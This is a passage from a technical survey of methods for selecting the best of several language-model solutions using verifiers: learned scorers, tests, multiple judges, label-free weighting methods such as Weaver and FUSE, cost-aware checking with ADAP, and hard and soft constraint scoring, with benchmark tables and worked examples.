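Topₙ keeps the scorer's value if it is among the n highest in the pool and otherwise replaces it with −∞, which rules the repair out. The second term is the repair's test score, as described earlier, except that the comparison on the project's existing tests excludes repairs already ruled out. Suppose repairs X and Y each pass eight tests and have scorer values of 0.9 and 0.3, while Z passes nine but falls outside the top n. X gets 8.9 and Y gets 8.3, so the system returns X. Because the scorer's value lies between 0 and 1, it can only break ties among the repairs that remain.

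Removing or replacing parts shows what each one contributes:

| Selection method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Learned scorer alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Scorer and the project's existing tests | 47.4% |
| Combination with tests from Agentless, an earlier system | 48.8% |
| Combination without the top-n step | 49.8% |
| Full combination | 51.0% |
| Oracle | 64.4% |

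The combination gained 16.6 points over a single attempt, nearly the sum of the two verifiers' separate gains of 8.4 and 9.3. This suggests that they mostly fail on different tasks. More than half of the gain over the scorer alone came from the project's existing tests. The top-n step added only 1.2 points, or six tasks. Jain and colleagues think it helps by keeping the harmful tests away from low-scoring repairs.

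Writing more tests was also a better use of computation than making more attempts. Going from 16 to 21 attempts raised the combination's accuracy from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the test-writing model five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, and usually took much less computation.

These results date from April 2025, and a selector has less room to improve on newer models. The models that Zou and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues tested in 2026 solved about three quarters of the same tasks in one attempt, and a perfect choice among three runs would have added only seven or eight points. A perfect choice would have added 30 points for Jain and colleagues' generator, although among 26 attempts instead of three.

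### Accuracy and calibration

A better scorer can change how these methods compare. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the records of coding agents. The model has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time. Like Jain and colleagues' scorer, it turns the probabilities of YES and NO into a score. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with 32 attempts per task from two Qwen generators. The DeepSWE verifiers are later versions of the two that Jain and colleagues built.

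| Verifier | Evidence | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, test-based | Tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, learned | Agent's record | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-Gym | Agent's record | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| SWE-RM | Agent's record | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the stronger generator, three of the four older verifiers did worse than a single attempt. SWE-RM beat both test-based verifiers by at least seven points. Shum and colleagues didn't combine SWE-RM with tests to select repairs, so the results don't show whether doing so would have improved on SWE-RM alone.

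Much of SWE-RM's lead over the older scorers may come from its longer context limit. Most earlier scorers had a limit of 32,000 tokens. With that limit, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of the attempts and solved 67.4% of the tasks with the stronger generator. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt and solved 74.4% of the tasks.

Shum and colleagues also found that scorers can differ greatly even when they improve selection accuracy by similar amounts. Two early versions of their model improved it by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUROC differed by 0.095. The better one was also about three times better calibrated. A scorer is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the solutions it scores at 0.9 are correct. To measure calibration, researchers group solutions by score and average the gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct solutions, weighting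 by group size. If 60 of 100 solutions with scores around 0.9 are correct, that group's gap is 0.3.

The difference appeared when the team used the two scorers as rewards to train a coding agent. Training improved steadily with the first scorer but collapsed with the second. The scorers differed in both AUROC and calibration, so we can't tell from this one pair which property mattered more.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but combinations also depend on their calibration. If we take the square root of every score in the original six-solution example, D still ranks first, so best-of-N still returns 42. But the total for 36 is now 1.83 and the total for 42 is 1.67, so weighted voting returns 36. Raising all the scores gave B and C, two poor solutions, much more weight. Systems that use a score to decide whether to return anything, or whether to run a resource-intensive check,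 are also sensitive to calibration.

Good calibration also takes more training data than good selection. Shum and colleagues found that scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could get worse at selection as the pool grew. Selection improved up to about 25,000 training attempts and then hardly changed, but the scorers kept getting better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong attempts up to 100,000. The calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 training attempts to about 0.07 with 100,000.

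### Counting approvals from many judges

Developers can also combine several verifiers of the same general kind. *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) uses language models as judges, each prompted to answer True or False about one aspect of a solution, such as its arithmetic, logic or units. Some judges answer at once, and others work through the solution step by step. The system returns the solution with the most approvals. Because every judge gives one vote, the system can count the votes without putting different scores on a common scale.

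The team wrote 20 such judges using Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and used problems with known answers to pick a subset of the judges for each benchmark. With 16 solutions per problem, counting approvals beat a majority vote in 25 of 32 combinations of generator and benchmark, tied in one and lost in six. The gains were largest for weak generators. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 36.7% with approval counting and 25.7% with the majority vote. For GPT-4o, the strongest generator, counting approvals did not beat the vote on any of the four benchmarks.

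Variety among the judges seems to help. In seven of eight comparisons, a varied set of judges did better than the same number of calls to the single best judge, though many of the differences were small and the GPQA test had only 100 questions. The method also needs a call to every judge for every solution, and Lifshitz and colleagues found that with small budgets, a plain vote over more solutions was more accurate.

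The main weakness of an unweighted vote among judges is that a poor judge counts as much as a good one. Weighting the judges by their accuracy would fix that, but measuring their accuracy normally requires labelled solutions.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Two verifiers that are both usually right will usually agree with each other. Statisticians have long used this fact to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect judges without knowing the right answers. In the simplest case, half of the solutions are correct, and verifier i gives the right verdict with probability aᵢ on correct and incorrect solutions alike. If the verifiers err independently, the rate at which verifiers i and j agree satisfies

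2 × agreement − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Suppose three verifiers make independent errors and have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The first two agree on 74% of the solutions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Someone who knows only these three rates can recover the accuracies. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If a₁ is the first verifier's accuracy, then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which gives a₁ = 0.9. The other two accuracies follow in the same way.

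The accuracies then become weights. If only the first verifier accepts a solution, a plain vote rejects it by two to one. With weights, the first verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by 9, and the other two verifiers' rejections divide them by 4 and by 1.5. The resulting odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour, a probability of 0.6.

The calculation depends heavily on the verifiers making mistakes independently. Suppose the second and third verifiers share a few mistakes, which raises their agreement from 56% to 60% without changing the accuracy of either. The same calculation now estimates the three accuracies as 0.81, 0.89 and 0.63, so the second verifier appears better than the first. Language models trained on similar data often share mistakes, as the experiments on cross-model consensus showed.

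*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called Weaver, which uses 33 reward models and prompted judges, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Weaver turns every score into a yes or no, discards the least reliable verifiers and finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair agrees. It assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent given whether the solution is correct. It also needs a rough estimate of the share of solutions that are correct, which it gets from labelled solutions to about 1% of the problems.

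With 100 solutions per problem from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% over four benchmarks. A single sample scored 68.4%, a majority vote 72.2% and the oracle 91.9%. Counting approvals in the style of Lifshitz and colleagues scored 71.6%, slightly below the majority vote. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 86.7% with one attempt, while Weaver used 100 solutions and dozens of verifiers to score one point higher.

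Running all the verifiers takes far more computation than generating the solutions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. The paper reports that this model kept at least 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by 99.97%. It also reports a fall from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs per problem, a saving of 97%, but these figures probably include generating the solutions. The small model is a parametric verifier trained with almost no human labels, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of the scores it learned from.

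### Combining verifiers without any labels

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labels. Its method compares verifiers three at a time and assumes that the errors in each group of three are independent, which is a weaker assumption than independence among all the verifiers at once. It also uses comparisons of pairs and triples to estimate the share of correct solutions, which Weaver has to estimate from labels. The method further assumes that more than half of the verifiers are better than chance, because otherwise agreement could mean that most of them are usually wrong.

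FUSE also measures, without labels, how badly the assumption fails. Let Σᵢⱼ be the covariance of the verdicts of verifiers i and j, which is high when they tend to accept the same solutions, and let Tᵢⱼₖ be the corresponding quantity for three verifiers. If the errors are independent, then for a fixed verifier k the ratio

Tᵢⱼₖ / Σᵢⱼ

is the same for every pair i and j. The more the ratio varies, the worse the violation. The method then works in four steps:

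1. Choose the threshold at which each verifier's score counts as a yes, so that the ratios vary as little as possible.
2. Estimate how often each verifier accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones.
3. For each solution, work out the probability that it is correct from every group of three verifiers, and average the results.
4. Fit a weighted combination of the original scores to these probabilities, and return the solution that it rates highest.

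Constant ratios don't prove that the verifiers are detecting correctness. If all the verifiers preferred long solutions and their verdicts were independent given length, the ratios would still be constant, but the method would estimate how well each verifier detects length. No amount of unlabelled data can rule this out.

The researchers tested FUSE on the solutions and verifier scores that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had collected. In this test, Weaver had labels for 5% of the problems. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, in percent.

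| Benchmark | One sample | Majority vote | Plain average of scores | Weaver | FUSE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.9 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 49.5 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
| MATH-500 | 78.0 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| MMLU | 82.6 | 84.1 | 92.4 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.9 | 74.4 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 92.0 |

FUSE matched Weaver without labels. But the plain average, which gives every verifier the same weight, provides most of the gain. Across the five benchmarks, it improves on a single sample by an average of about 15 points, and the estimated weights add about four more. It also beats the best single verifier, even one chosen using the answer key. Averaging did much worse in the Weaver paper, at 75.4% on MATH-500, because that test averaged only ten reward models that ranked highly on a general leaderboard.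 Having many varied verifiers seems to matter more than weighting them precisely.

The results for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B were more mixed. FUSE scored higher than Weaver on MATH-500 (83.9% to 74.8%) but lower on GPQA (40.5% to 47.1%). Oracle accuracy on GPQA was 95.2%, but this is weak evidence of what a verifier could find, because 100 attempts at a four-option question will usually include the right option by luck.

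Labels from the wrong kind of problem can give worse results than no labels. The researchers mixed questions from all five benchmarks and gave Weaver labels only for GPQA questions. With the smaller generator, Weaver scored 58.4%, the plain average 64.2% and FUSE 65.2%. FUSE can estimate the verifiers' accuracies separately for each problem, so it doesn't depend on which problems were labelled.

Combining verifiers adds little when they can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues sampled 50 solutions from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. They kept only questions with at least one correct solution, so a perfect verifier would score 100%. A random pick scored 52.1%, the plain average of seven verifiers 51.4%, Weaver 51.2% and FUSE 54.3%. FUSE therefore closed less than 5% of the gap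 between a random pick and a perfect verifier. They also tested 123 problems adapted from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the verifiers were similar in quality and erred almost independently. FUSE and the plain average both scored 63.8% on these problems, compared with 57.7% for a majority vote.

### Ranking before an expensive check

When a reliable check is slow or costly, such as running a large test suite, a score that is quick to compute can be used to choose which solutions to check first. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) shows how to find a solution that passes at the lowest total cost. The answer depends on h(r), the probability that a solution with score r will pass the check.

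If the system knows h and how the scores are distributed, the best policy is a simple threshold. It checks a solution if its chance of passing is above τ and otherwise discards it and generates another. The threshold solves

c_check × E[max(h(R) − τ, 0)] = τ × c_sample

where c_check is the cost of one check, c_sample is the cost of generating and scoring one solution, and E is the average over the scores R. The expected total cost is c_check/τ.

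Suppose 20% of the solutions to a problem get a high score and half of these pass, while the other 80% get a low score and 5% of these pass. Generating a solution takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. The equation gives a threshold of τ = 1/3, so the system should check only the high-scoring solutions, and it will use 30 units on average before one passes. Checking every solution would use about 79. If a check took only 0.1 units, the threshold would fall to about 1% and the system should check every solution.

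In practice, h is unknown and varies from problem to problem. The researchers' method, ADAP, works in rounds, roughly doubling the budget each time. In each round it generates more solutions, ranks all unchecked ones, including those from earlier rounds, and checks the highest-ranked. It stops when one passes, so only hard problems lead to large pools and many checks.

ADAP uses the scores only to rank solutions, so they don't have to be calibrated. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected cost is provably at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge. That factor is too large to usefully predict the actual cost, but it is the same for every problem. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that no method can give such a guarantee without some assumption about how scores relate to passing.

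ADAP was tested on mathematics problems from HMMT, with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM providing the score, and on LiveCodeBench programs, with a learned scorer for code. The costs were again 1 and 10. A fixed plan generates the same number of solutions for every problem and checks the same number of top-ranked ones.

| Policy | Mean cost, HMMT | Mean cost, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan for each trial, chosen with hindsight | 602 | 180 |
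| ADAP | 1,819 | 748 |
| Cheapest fixed plan that always succeeds | 4,597 | 3,788 |

A fixed plan that used as much compute as ADAP succeeded in only 74.4% of trials on HMMT and 88.0% on LiveCodeBench. Knowing each problem's difficulty in advance would also help. Separate plans for five difficulty groups used 1,584 units of compute on HMMT and 799 on LiveCodeBench, about the same as ADAP.

The experiments include only the 27 of 60 HMMT problems and the 83 LiveCodeBench problems that had at least one correct solution in the pool. On a problem that the generator can't solve, ADAP would keep using compute until someone stopped it. In mathematics, the resource-intensive check was a comparison with the answer key, which a user wouldn't have. The programming experiment is closer to real use because a developer may have a slow but thorough test suite.

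If a reliable check follows the scorer, an overrated wrong solution only wastes a check, whereas in best-of-N it becomes the returned answer. Ranking solutions before checking them also helps when the check is imperfect. In the earlier example of a filter that accepts 5% of wrong solutions, raising the share of correct solutions among its inputs from 5% to 50% raises the share correct among those it accepts from 51% to 95%.

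### Hard vetoes and soft scores

Many tasks call for several checks at once, some strict and others a matter of degree. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, separate the two. A candidate has to pass every hard check, such as whether a program parses, imports its libraries and runs on a sample input. Soft checks, such as the share of tests passed or a judge's rating of code quality, then rank the candidates that remain. Each soft check v gives candidate a a value p between 0 and 1, and the score is

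S(a) = Σ wᵥ log pᵥ(a)

where wᵥ is the weight of the check. Checks related to safety have their own weights, so that a near-violation lowers the score sharply. The published formula has a minus sign in front of the safety term, which would reward violations, but the text makes the intention clear.

Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the values, so one very low value can leave a candidate with a low combined score. A good value on one check can also make up for a poor value on another. Suppose program X passes 90% of the tests and has a quality rating of 0.5, while program Y passes 60% and has a rating of 0.9. With equal weights, Y wins by 0.54 to 0.45.

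A language model chose the soft checks and weights separately for each task, after reading the task but before seeing any candidates. Ramesh and Huang found no measurable benefit from this step. Equal weights did at least as well for three of the four generators on CWEval, a set of 25 programming tasks graded for correctness and security, and for all four on question answering with retrieved documents. The candidates that passed the hard checks had such similar soft scores that changing the weights rarely changed the winner.

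The full method beat returning the first solution by between 1 and 12 points on CWEval, with larger gains when the first solution was often poor. Those results overstate the method's benefit, because its soft checks included the tests that CWEval uses for grading. The largest gain in security, from 66% to 94%, is also questionable because the method returned nothing on 16% of that generator's tasks, which the grading counts as safe. On the question-answering benchmark, two of the soft checks used information from the reference answers.

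The 150 programming problems from LiveCodeBench are a better test, but the grading tests still included the public ones, which favours selecting programs by tests. The figures are the average share of hidden tests that the returned program passed.

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Codestral-22B |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | 48.1% | 38.0% |
| Hard checks, then soft checks with equal weights | 64.3% | 56.8% |
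| Hard checks, then soft checks with chosen weights | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Hard checks, then share of tests passed | 67.6% | 60.1% |

The best method used test results as its only soft check. Code quality and complexity were much weaker signs of whether a program was correct, so including them sometimes ranked a program like Y above one like X. Jain and colleagues' formula avoids this because the learned scorer first removes the repairs it rates lowest, then only breaks ties between repairs that pass the same number of tests.
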